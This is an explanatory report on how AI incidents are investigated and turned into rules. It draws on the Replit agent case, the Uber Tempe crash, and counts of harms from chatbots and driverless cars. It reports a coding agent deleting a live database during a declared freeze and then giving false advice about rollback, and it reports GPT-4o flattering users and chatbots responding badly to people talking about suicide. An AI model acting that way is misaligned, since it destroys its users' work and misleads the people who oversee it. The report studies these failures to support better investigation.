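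AI investigators could run tests that weren't possible at Moerdijk, where no one could repeat the reactor explosion with a different catalyst. With the same model, settings and inputs, they can rerun an agent and change one thing at a time. Suppose an agent deletes a file in 12 of 100 reruns, but in only 3 of 100 when the user's warning comes right before the last step. That would be direct evidence that the warning's position mattered, though with so few runs chance might account for some of the gap. Ezell and colleagues therefore want incident reports to give the system's exact version and settings, and want developers to prepare secure ways for investigators to use it. However, reruns are informative only if they reproduce the original conditions accurately, and the tools and websites the agent used may have changed since the incident.

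### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reported that this happened during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version.

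Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly within days. He wrote that an agent working in development, where programmers try things out, had deleted data from production, the version in real use, and called this unacceptable. Replit began to separate the two databases automatically, worked on its rollback system and announced a mode in which the agent could plan but not change the code.

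The table sorts the possible factors using the framework of Ezell and colleagues. A factor is "established" if the party in the best position to know has confirmed it, "alleged" if it rests on one side's account or on the agent's own replies, and "unknowable" if the public sources cannot settle it.

| Possible factor | Group | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could reach the production database from development | Contextual (tools) | Established | Masad confirmed it, and Replit changed the design |
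| The freeze was only an instruction, and no software enforced it | System (scaffolding) | Alleged | Lemkin's account suggests it; the planning mode fits, but Masad did not describe the mechanism |
| The agent misread empty query results as a fault | Cognitive (understanding) | Alleged | Only the agent's later replies |
| The agent gave wrong advice about rollback | Cognitive (understanding) | Established | Lemkin recovered the data |
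| The agent lost track of the freeze, or registered it and put another goal first | Cognitive (observation or decision-making) | Unknowable | Would need the reasoning trace |
| Lemkin's instructions were unclear or in conflict | Contextual (task) | Unknowable | Would need the full prompts |
| Training or the system prompt made such an action more likely | System | Unknowable | Would need internal documents and tests |

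Some of these labels are debatable. One could call the access to production a system factor, because Replit designed the platform that way. Ezell and colleagues expect such overlaps and advise investigators to use whichever group is most useful for finding a remedy. The false advice about rollback probably made the incident worse by delaying recovery, though it did not cause the deletion. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes a passage from what appears to be Replit's documentation, in which a rollback covers "any database changes". So the correct information existed, but nobody outside Replit can tell whether the agent had it.

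The most quoted explanation for the deletion is among the weakest. Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin pressed the agent for reasons, one of its replies was that it had "panicked instead of thinking". A language model can produce a plausible account of its own behaviour on request, and the agent gave this one after the event, to someone already asking what had gone wrong. That makes it a much poorer source than a reasoning trace from the moment of the deletion.

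The databases do not settle these questions either. The AIID's entry, *Incident 1152*, uses "reportedly" for most of the story. The OECD monitor's AI-written entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), calls the event an incident partly because of "permanent data loss". That conflicts with Fortune's report that Lemkin got the data back, and with his own post, quoted by the news site LatestLY, that the rollback had worked after all.

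The established facts are enough to support a rule that separates agents in development from production data. Without access to that data, an agent can't delete it, whatever goes wrong in its reasoning. Separation is a good fix, and Replit didn't need a long investigation to find it. But it doesn't help when an agent has to work on live data to do its job. Writing a rule for that case requires knowing why Replit's agent acted against its instructions, and no public information explains that.

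### Labels for technical causes

Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor devised the AIID's taxonomy of technical causes, called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). According to Sidhu and colleagues, an annotator records what the system was for (such as recognising faces), which technology it used (such as a particular kind of neural network) and which technical failure led to the misbehaviour. The annotator marks each label "known" or "potential", depending on how firmly the evidence supports it.

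Marking each label as "known" or "potential" is a sensible way to handle thin evidence. In the Replit case, an annotator could safely mark the goal, writing software, as "known", but could mark most explanations for the agent's behaviour only as "potential". However, "potential" covers anything from a strong suspicion to a reasonable guess, and it doesn't indicate what evidence would settle the matter. Someone who counted the labels without the marks would also be counting guesses as if they were known.

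A GMF label can be correct but too broad to base a safety rule on. In one AIID incident, Luda, a Korean chatbot, made offensive remarks about minority groups. The GMF label for the cause is "distributional bias", which here means roughly that the training data gave the model a skewed picture. Ezell and colleagues point out that fuller information could reveal a more precise cause, such as instructions that skewed the feedback from people rating the chatbot's answers. A developer could then rewrite those instructions.

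Broad labels can also hide differences between incidents. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example from Paeth and colleagues in which the same model of self-driving car has two crashes, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign. With little information, an annotator might record the same harm and the same technical cause for both, though an engineer would have to fix a different problem in each. In *Why We Need to Know More*, Turri and Dzombak (2022) use terms from biology to argue that AI incident taxonomies rely on the "phenotype", what an observer can see, which makes it hard to identify the "genotype", the underlying factors. They propose collecting more of the evidence that investigators need, including data about a system's inputs and training and a longer timeline of how its developers changed it.

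### How objective are the findings?

The Moerdijk table suggests that investigators find the kind of cause their method leads them to look for. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, reached the same conclusion from eight accident investigation manuals. They examined each manual's assumptions about how accidents happen, the kinds of factor it covers and the steps it prescribes. All eight manuals relied on what they call complex linear models, in which several lines of cause and effect combine, much as in Reason's Swiss cheese model. Lundberg and colleagues add "What-You-Find-Is-What-You-Fix", because the causes investigators found typically became specific problems for somebody to fix.

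If a manual leaves out a kind of factor, investigators are unlikely to report it, and nobody will write a safety standard to address it. This bias affects which true factors get reported more than whether the reported factors are true, because physical evidence would stop any competent team from blaming, for example, a cable that was intact. The study compares manuals, so it can't show how far two teams would disagree about the same accident.

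Newer methods have the same problem. An analyst who looks for missing controls, as Leveson recommends, will nearly always find some, because no organisation controls everything. Ezell and colleagues' categories of cognitive error have a similar weakness, since an analyst can describe almost any harmful action by an agent as a failure of observation, understanding, decision-making or action. Such a label is informative only when analysts can use the logs to rule out the alternatives.

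One response is to have investigators consider a wider range of factors. *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008) describes a method, used in the Swedish nuclear industry since the 1990s, based on giving human, technical and organisational factors equal attention. This helps prevent investigators from stopping at the operator's mistake, but it assumes that the factors deserve equal attention, and some accidents are mostly technical. Time also limits investigations. *A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)* (Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson, 2022) examines organisations with excellent safety records, such as air traffic control providers, and notes that even advanced methods are subject to the pressures of everyday work.

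Investigators also know the outcome, which exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was after learning that it happened. An alarm that sounded before the Moerdijk explosion now looks like an obvious warning, but the operators heard it as one of the alarms they expected during any restart. Reiman and Rollenhagen discuss this bias together with attribution error, the habit of explaining what people do by their character and overlooking their circumstances. They observe that experts sometimes explain a major accident in a way that fits their existing theory of safety, so that even a disaster doesn't prove the theory wrong.

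Attribution error is easy to commit with AI agents too. Lemkin's statement that Replit had gone "rogue" and the agent's remark about panic both direct attention to the agent's supposed character. But the public record establishes only one contributing factor to the deletion itself, the access that Replit's design gave the agent, which is a circumstance rather than a character trait. One way to guard against both biases is to ask what information each controller had at the time, as CAST analysts do, but they need the original records to answer.

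### Who gets to see the evidence

For AI systems, most of those records belong to the company whose product caused the harm, and they may not last. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed with some approved customers to store nothing unless the law required it. There are good privacy reasons for storing logs only briefly, but if a victim first notices the harm after two months, the logs may already be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, extend that period when somebody needs to investigate, and keep logs longer where agents handle things like money.

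A company can investigate its own product with full access, but outsiders then have to trust the result, and the company has little incentive to publish embarrassing findings. Regulators may be able to demand the data but lack the technical skill to analyse it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants independent researchers to investigate root causes. According to The Decoder's report on the proposal, they would have to determine whether the behaviour stems from particular training runs and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

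OpenAI let outside researchers examine a July 2026 incident, and they worked on its premises for a total of six days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). That report gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, but *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) states that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July.

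Investigators limited to a few weeks of logs can establish much of what happened in those weeks, but they cannot trace a cause to an earlier decision about training or design. A public agency with legal powers can set its own scope, as the US National Transportation Safety Board did after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

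## How does a finding become a rule?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated for 20 months. Most incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) have no official investigation report, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). The paper cites a study by Carl Macrae that identified 24 sources of risk from published accounts of the Tempe crash alone. If thorough findings readily become rules, the findings from Tempe should have done so.

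### The crash, second by second

Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had installed its own driving system in the car, a Volvo XC90. The system used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The table follows the reconstruction in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

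| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg; the system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detects her; the system now classifies her as "other" and predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | "Vehicle", still stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other", and the predicted path between standing still and driving along the next lane |
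| 2.6 | 44.6 | "Bicycle", stationary |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | "Other", stationary and partly in the car's path; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; it is too late to steer around her, and a one-second pause before any emergency braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The pause ends, an alarm sounds and the system starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the wheel |
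| 0.7 after impact | 37 | The operator brakes |

The sensors detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away and tracked her until the crash. But each time her classification changed, the system discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Without that record, it could not tell that she was walking steadily across the road, and it treated each new object as either standing still or driving along the next lane. The system also assigned pedestrians a goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. It might still have predicted her path from her speed if it had classified her as a pedestrian throughout, but it never classified her as one.

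Uber deliberately included the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The system waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not warn the operator when the pause began. After the pause, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, without trying to reduce the force of the impact. At 43 mph and with braking limited to 7 metres per second squared, the car needed at least 27 metres to stop. Herzberg was roughly 22 metres away when the pause began.

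The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed.

### From findings to recommendations

The NTSB names one "probable cause" for each accident and then lists contributing factors. Here the probable cause was that the operator failed to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Three contributing factors concerned Uber, and the NTSB attributed all three to a poor safety culture. The other two were that Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transport department provided weak oversight of testing.

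The NTSB made six recommendations, two of them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The table pairs recommendations with factors based on the reasoning in the NTSB's analysis, because the NTSB did not assign a recommendation to each factor.

| Factor | Evidence | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's distraction (probable cause) | Her gaze was on the phone for most of the last six seconds | Arizona: require test plans that deal with inattentive operators |
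| Uber's inadequate risk assessment | Uber switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking and did not fully replace it | Uber: finish setting up a safety management system |
| Uber's ineffective oversight of operators | Managers rarely checked the video from inside the cars | Uber: the same |
| Uber's lack of measures against complacency | Uber had cut the crew from two people to one | Uber: the same; Arizona: the same test plans |
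| Herzberg's crossing | No crosswalk at that point; methamphetamine in her blood | None |
| Arizona's insufficient oversight | No application or review for tests with an operator on board | Arizona: have experts review applications before granting permits; the association of state vehicle officials: urge other states to require and review applications |
| Not on the list of factors: no federal check on test plans | Companies could choose whether to send NHTSA a safety report, and NHTSA did not evaluate the reports | NHTSA: make the reports compulsory; evaluate them, including how companies monitor operators |

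Uber had evidence of the danger before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against phones, retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. It usually checked the video only after someone reported a possible breach, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at footage of the Tempe operator. In the autumn of 2017, Uber also stopped putting a second person in each car. It treated the 18 cases as a matter of discipline and, in the NTSB's judgement, did not adequately recognise the wider problem of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works.

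The two recommendations to NHTSA do not follow from any factor on the official list. Investigators looked beyond the causes of this crash to what might prevent another, at Uber or elsewhere. That is reasonable for a safety board, but it makes the recommendations easier for a reluctant regulator to resist, because nobody had found that the missing federal check contributed to Herzberg's death.

### What each addressee did

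Uber acted first, making most of its changes long before the NTSB published its report. It stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it started again in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, each car carried two operators. A camera sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds. Uber left the Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second pause and changed the software to keep an object's history when reclassifying it.

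Uber also simulated the crash with its new software, which recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is encouraging but a fairly weak test, because the engineers already knew which crash they had to prevent.

The formal recommendation to Uber was to complete its safety management system, a company-wide procedure for finding and controlling risks. Uber expected to finish by 2024. In December 2020, however, it agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer of such vehicles, so Uber would not complete the plan itself.

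The clearest change to a public rule came in Pennsylvania, although the NTSB had addressed no recommendations to the state. Members of a state task force told the NTSB that the crash, and the way Uber ran its tests, had significantly influenced the guidance they published in July 2018. Under that guidance, a company that wanted to test above 25 mph needed either a second operator in the front or enhanced training for a single one. The guidance was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had applied for permits by the time of the NTSB's report. That report came out 16 months after the guidance, but Pennsylvania's officials could already see that one distracted person had been the only safeguard.

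Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but other companies could keep testing there as Uber had. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a web page updated in April 2026, still lists both recommendations to Arizona as awaiting a response.

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state and local officials, had an easier task. The NTSB asked it to tell the states about the crash and encourage them to review test plans. In a letter to another federal agency, the NTSB (2023) lists this recommendation as closed after acceptable action, which means the association did what the NTSB asked but doesn't show that any state changed its rules.

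The NTSB (2019) wrote to NHTSA on 11 December and asked for a response within 90 days. NHTSA (2020) declined after 86 days, writing that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such reports for safety. It considered voluntary disclosure the best and quickest approach for the time being and promised to revisit the matter once there was more agreement. NHTSA asked the NTSB to class this as an acceptable response, but the NTSB classed it as unacceptable and had not changed the classification by April 2026.

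NHTSA had a point, because the NTSB itself conceded that it would be difficult to develop a standard measure of how well a self-driving system perceives its surroundings. But the NTSB also wanted NHTSA to check whether companies monitor their operators, which doesn't require a new metric. Voluntary disclosure had also produced little. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 companies had sent NHTSA a safety report, with widely varying detail, while 62 had permits to test in California with an operator on board.

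NHTSA later asked for public comments on a possible safety framework for automated driving. In its response, the NTSB (2021) again called for a requirement that safety-critical information about test vehicles be available and evaluated. Five years later, the NTSB still found no federal requirement for companies to manage the risks of testing self-driving vehicles on public roads.

There is little sign that the investigation influenced UL 4600, a technical standard for assessing the safety of self-driving vehicles, developed by the testing organisation UL and the company Edge Case Research. The NTSB mentions the standard only as a draft due for approval by the end of 2019, so the NTSB's recommendations probably came too late to shape the first edition. UL 4600 also focuses on finished vehicles, and the NTSB did not expect it to cover testing comprehensively. The people drafting the standard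 must have known about the crash, but the NTSB draws no connection between the crash and the standard.

### Where findings get lost

The NTSB cannot make rules. The US Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, must by law answer the NTSB's recommendations in writing but does not have to carry them out, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Committee Looks at Federal Roles in AV Safety*.

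Because the NTSB does not regulate anybody, it is free to criticise the regulator. It also does not assign blame, and the law bars people from using its accident reports in lawsuits for damages. Companies therefore have less reason to hide things from it, and Uber, a party to the investigation, gave it a comprehensive set of data. McGregor's explanation of why AI companies keep quiet, that a frank account would help a plaintiff's lawyer, applies much less here. But the NTSB's recommendations have an effect only to the extent that their recipients are willing to act on them.

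Some findings never become recommendations. The most distinctive technical failure in Tempe was that the system discarded its record of where Herzberg had been whenever it reclassified her. Uber fixed this, and the NTSB describes both the fault and the fix, but in its six recommendations it does not ask other developers to check their software for the fault. An engineer elsewhere would have to read a long report to learn of the problem.

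A recommendation can also fail to reach companies that need it. In 2017, before the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked six makers of partly automated cars to develop better ways of sensing whether the driver was paying attention. It did so after a fatal 2016 crash in Florida involving a partly automated Tesla. Uber was not one of the six because it was testing a prototype rather than selling such cars, but its operators were just as likely to lose concentration.

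The same factor has recurred since. Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the Tempe report that the operator had glanced at her phone 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. In 2026, after crashes of Ford vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require partly automated cars to warn drivers about repeated short glances away from the road.

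### Costs and accident counts

Many of the Department of Transportation's refusals concern cost, according to the Eno Center for Transportation. Federal agencies have to weigh the costs of a safety regulation against its benefits, but the NTSB does not have to do this for its recommendations. NHTSA did not mention cost in its reply about Tempe, but a compulsory scheme would eventually have raised the question.

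In simplified form, the yearly benefit of a rule that prevents deaths is

$$B = \lambda \, e \, V$$

where λ is the number of deaths a year from the kind of accident in question, *e* is the share of them that the rule would prevent, and *V* is the value in money that the regulator places on preventing one death. The rule passes if *B* is greater than its yearly cost. To estimate λ, regulators often look at the past. If *D* people died in *T* years, they take λ to be *D*/*T*.

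This works well for common accidents. When NHTSA adopted a rule in 2024 requiring automatic emergency braking in new cars, it could estimate that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year because it had many recorded crashes to draw on. Even so, the rule came 29 years after the NTSB made its first recommendation about collision-avoidance technology, in 1995.

The same calculation gives a very different result for test vehicles. Tempe was the first fatal crash of a vehicle under the control of a developmental self-driving system, and one death in three years gives λ = 1/3. The benefit is about $2.2 million a year if compulsory, properly evaluated safety reports would prevent half of all deaths in tests and *V* is $13 million, close to the figure the Department of Transportation has used in recent years. Divided among the 62 companies with Californian permits, the benefit is about $35,000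 each, so the rule fails if complying costs a company more than that. On 17 March 2018, the day before the crash, the same calculation would have put the benefit at zero, although Uber's cars were just as dangerous then.

The error can be much larger for rare disasters. Suppose an AI system has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people. The expected toll is ten deaths a year, and a rule that halved the chance would be worth $65 million a year. But the chance of no such accident in ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, and a regulator who then counted past deaths would value the rule at nothing. If the accident did happen, the count would give at least 100 deaths a year, at least ten times the expected toll. Although these estimates would be correct on average over many possible decades, the regulator has records from only one.

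Cost-benefit analysis doesn't require λ to come from past accidents. A regulator can use a forecast, or ask how likely the harm would have to be for the rule to justify its cost. If the rule in the last example cost $6.5 million a year, it would break even if the harm had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. Experts may be able to judge whether the true chance is above or below that, even if they can't agree on a figure. US guidance on regulatory analysis allows this approach.

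People can imagine a disaster big enough to justify almost any rule. Asking for evidence of past victims before making a rule is a crude protection against this, which is probably the best argument for counting accidents. But it also means a new kind of harm tends to get its first rule after somebody has been hurt.

### Rules that did not wait for investigators

Companies and legislatures do not have to pass the test that binds US federal agencies, and they can move faster. Three AI rules show what they act on instead.

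OpenAI's changes to its release process came closest to being based on an investigation of causes, although publicity prompted them and the company investigated itself. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, users began posting examples of ChatGPT absurdly flattering them, and the company started to withdraw the update on 28 April. In an account published a few days later, OpenAI named a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as one of the changes it suspected of causing the flattery.

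OpenAI was much more definite about how the update came to be released. Some of its testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery, and it released the update because its other tests and a trial with users looked good. It then committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as possible grounds for blocking a release, and planned to let some users try new versions early. These changes address the part of the failure that OpenAI understood best. However, outsiders can't check its findings, and OpenAI can change its process whenever it likes.

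Litigation did more to shape SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill three months later, and Garcia campaigned for it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025. By then, another family had sued OpenAI over their son's death. The law requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

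No court had decided by then whether a chatbot had contributed to either death. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal evidence, but legislators mostly had only the complaints, which give one side's account. From these they could learn what might have gone wrong, but not whether a reminder every three hours would have helped. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia, so the evidence in her case may never come out at a trial.

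The European Union's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery resulted mainly from publicity. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got xAI's chatbot Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, which caused an international outcry. Legislators later added the ban to the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the EU's AI Act, which had not included one. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the ban will apply from 2 December 2026 and also covers child sexual abuse material. The Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok in January 2026, but under a different law, and the ban does not depend on its outcome.

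A rule that rests on publicity can still be a good one. A tool that undresses people in photographs harms them in an obvious way, so legislators could aim the ban at the right target without an investigation. It is much less obvious why a long conversation with a chatbot ends badly. The cause might be the way the company trained the model, the length of the conversation, or a failure to direct the user to human help, and each of these calls for a different rule. California therefore needed a causal investigation more than the EU did.

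### Which incidents draw a response

Some incidents attract more publicity and lawsuits than others. Richards and colleagues looked for patterns in the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the AIID held on 10 March 2025. Since 2023, its editors have marked reports that contain a "response", originally defined as a public statement from the developer or deployer. The researchers found 163 such reports across 48 incidents and read everything filed under those incidents.

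Only five of the 163 responses were official statements of the intended kind. (The paper gives the total as 64 at one point, but 163 matches its finding that 97 per cent did not fit the definition.) One of the five was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016. The companies said they intended to learn from what had happened, but did not say what they had learned or would do differently. The other responses were mostly remarks to journalists, often blaming a customer or supplier, or reactions from victims, schools and politicians.

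The Richards study found that incidents were less likely to draw a response when it was clear who was responsible. Incidents in which the same known organisation had built and deployed the system made up 45 per cent of the database but only 33 per cent of the incidents with responses. For incidents in which both developer and deployer were unknown, the shares were 9.4 per cent and 29 per cent. About 80 per cent of these incidents involved deepfakes, and the responses came from the people affected and from legislators. Richards and colleagues suggest that victims who had nobody to hold responsible under existing law pressed for new laws instead.

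The main example is a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where fake nude images of female students circulated in 2023. Parents organised, a 14-year-old student and her mother lobbied in Washington, the state committed to drafting a new law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill. The politicians acted even though the police had not recovered any of the images, which hampered the search for whoever had made them.

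These percentages rest on small numbers, since 29 per cent of 48 is about 14 incidents. Timing may also explain part of the pattern. Editors began marking responses in 2023, just as deepfakes were becoming common, so older incidents of other kinds were less likely to be marked. The researchers warn that the AIID relies on English-language news and is not a representative sample.

Companies' responses also seemed to depend on who was harmed. Microsoft wrote a blog post when Tay insulted ordinary users, but opened an inquiry within a month when a later Microsoft product harmed an organisation. These are only two cases, several years apart, and Richards and colleagues call the evidence tentative. Large technology companies did more for users when a regulator could apply an existing law on trade or data protection.

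Harm done by public bodies drew surprisingly little response, even when it was as serious as wrongful arrest. The researchers found only one response to incidents in which a government body used a system from a known outside developer. It described new safeguards on the Detroit police's use of facial recognition, introduced after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

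## Which failures go unrecorded, and how many?

The false arrests in Detroit were recorded in a database, but many harms never are. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that can keep a harm out. The table applies these filters to two of their examples. They think a database is very likely to include the first, a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates, and unlikely to include the second, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people who live in certain postcodes. They give no pass rates, so the table's percentages are only illustrative.

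| Filter | What has to happen | Fatal crash | Biased credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and somebody could notice it | 99% | 20% |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises it as an AI failure | 95% | 20% |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and the record survives | 98% | 50% |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | 95% | 10% |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 90% | 30% |
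| Scope | The report fits the database's definitions | 98% | 80% |
| All six | | 77% | 0.05% |

Each percentage is the share of cases that pass a filter among those that passed all the filters above it. Coverage, the share of all cases that reach the database, is therefore the product of the six pass rates:

$$C = p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4 \, p_5 \, p_6$$

Six filters can together exclude most cases even when no single one is severe. If four in five cases pass each filter, only 26 per cent pass all six, and if half pass each one, fewer than 2 per cent do. If each harm in the table happened 2,000 times, the database would hold about 1,540 of the crashes and one of the credit decisions. A reader might then conclude that the crashes were more than a thousand times as common.

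A reform aimed at one filter may achieve little. A law that made lenders disclose every record they had would raise the disclosure rate for credit scores from 10 to 100 per cent. Coverage would rise tenfold, but only to about 1 in 200, because most cases drop out before anybody records them. The same people also tend to be at a disadvantage at several filters. Someone who is poor or lives in a remote place is less likely to learn what happened, and less likely to find a lawyer or journalist who will take it up.

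For someone writing a safety standard, whether the database contains any credit decisions may matter more than how many it contains. If the model harmed 10,000 borrowers and each case had an independent 1-in-2,000 chance of being recorded, the probability of at least one record would be over 99 per cent. But the chances are not independent. If the lender never tells borrowers that a model scored them, all 10,000 cases are missed for the same reason and the whole failure mode goes unrecorded. A single lawsuit can bring that failure mode into the database, and Mengesha and colleagues rate bias cases that people take to court as moderately likely to be recorded.

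### Chatbots and self-harm

For one kind of harm, Mengesha and colleagues compared the databases with estimates from usage data. They looked at conversations in which American users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged the harm or failed to discourage it. They estimated that there were 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, while their search of the AIID found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

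No public source counts these conversations, so the estimates start from ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered about 140 million in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025. Assuming that 18 per cent of them were American, and scaling up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic, gives 34 million weekly chatbot users in the United States at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.

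OpenAI reported that around 0.15 per cent of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If the same share holds for every chatbot, and each of these users has one such conversation a week, there would be about 365,000 such conversations a week by December 2025. The yearly totals would be about 4 million for 2024 and 12 million for 2025.

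Finally, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often the chatbot responded badly. They used OpenAI's published comparisons of how often its successive models gave "desired" and "undesired" responses, and inferred that about 60 per cent of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
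| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 33% |

The ratio of 2 AIID entries to an estimated 2.4 million conversations, about one in a million, is not an under-reporting rate, because the two numbers count different things. Both entries for 2024 concern a person who died, while the estimate counts conversations, most of which presumably did not end in an injury. Many would not meet the AIID's definition of an incident even if an editor could read them all. The AIID also counts things the estimate does not, as three of the 12 entries for 2025 are about safety tests that drew out bad responses. Another is about the OpenAI figures that underlie the estimate, so the database is not an independent check on it.

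The estimate is also rough. It extends one company's figures to the whole industry, although companion chatbots such as Character.AI's are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. OpenAI measured its models on "challenging" conversations, so 60 per cent is probably too high for ordinary ones. The figure of 243 million weekly users is close to the total number of American adults who use the internet, about 249 million, which suggests that the method counts people who use two chatbots twice.

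A real under-reporting rate would need to count recorded failures and all failures in the same unit. For example, investigators could examine the chat logs of everyone who died by suicide in one state in one year, decide which deaths a chatbot had contributed to, and check how many of those deaths were in the AIID.

The estimates are more useful for comparing the two years, because an error that inflates both by the same factor cancels out. Exposure here means the conversations about suicide or self-harm, since each one gave a chatbot the chance to respond badly. Exposure roughly tripled, while the number of conversations with a bad response rose by a factor of about 1.7. Harm per exposure therefore fell by nearly half:

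$$\frac{4/12}{2.4/4} = \frac{0.33}{0.60} \approx 0.56$$

On these estimates, the average chatbot conversation became safer, but total harm rose because many more people were using chatbots. Someone who looked only at the AIID, where entries rose from 2 to 12, might have concluded instead that chatbots had become six times as dangerous.

Not every error cancels out, though. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, this conclusion had a weight of 59 per cent in their model. The possibility that exposure and harm per exposure had both risen had a weight of 10 per cent, and the remaining 32 per cent was on the data being too uncertain to tell.

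The paper also acknowledges that its method misses changes within a year, which matters a good deal here. If 8 per cent of 365,000 weekly conversations went badly in December 2025, that is about 29,000 a week. The average for 2024 was about 46,000. So on the paper's assumptions, total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but by the end of 2025 the weekly figure had fallen below the 2024 average.

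Driverless cars show the same pattern, and the data on them are better because their makers and operators must report certain crashes to NHTSA. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

### Harms that leave few traces

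For most other harms, nobody has even a rough total, only signs that incidents are missing from the records. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) sorted 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC by what had gone wrong. Of these, 198 involved malicious use, often with deepfakes, and three involved the computing power and other resources that AI consumes.

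Those numbers partly reflect how the databases define an incident. Both require a single event, but damage to the environment or a slow loss of creative skill builds up over years without one. Li and colleagues also expect few reports of problems found during development and testing, because companies have little reason to publish them. People who secretly use AI at work or in their studies also have an obvious reason to keep quiet. But deepfakes are sensational and easy to understand, so the databases may overrepresent them.

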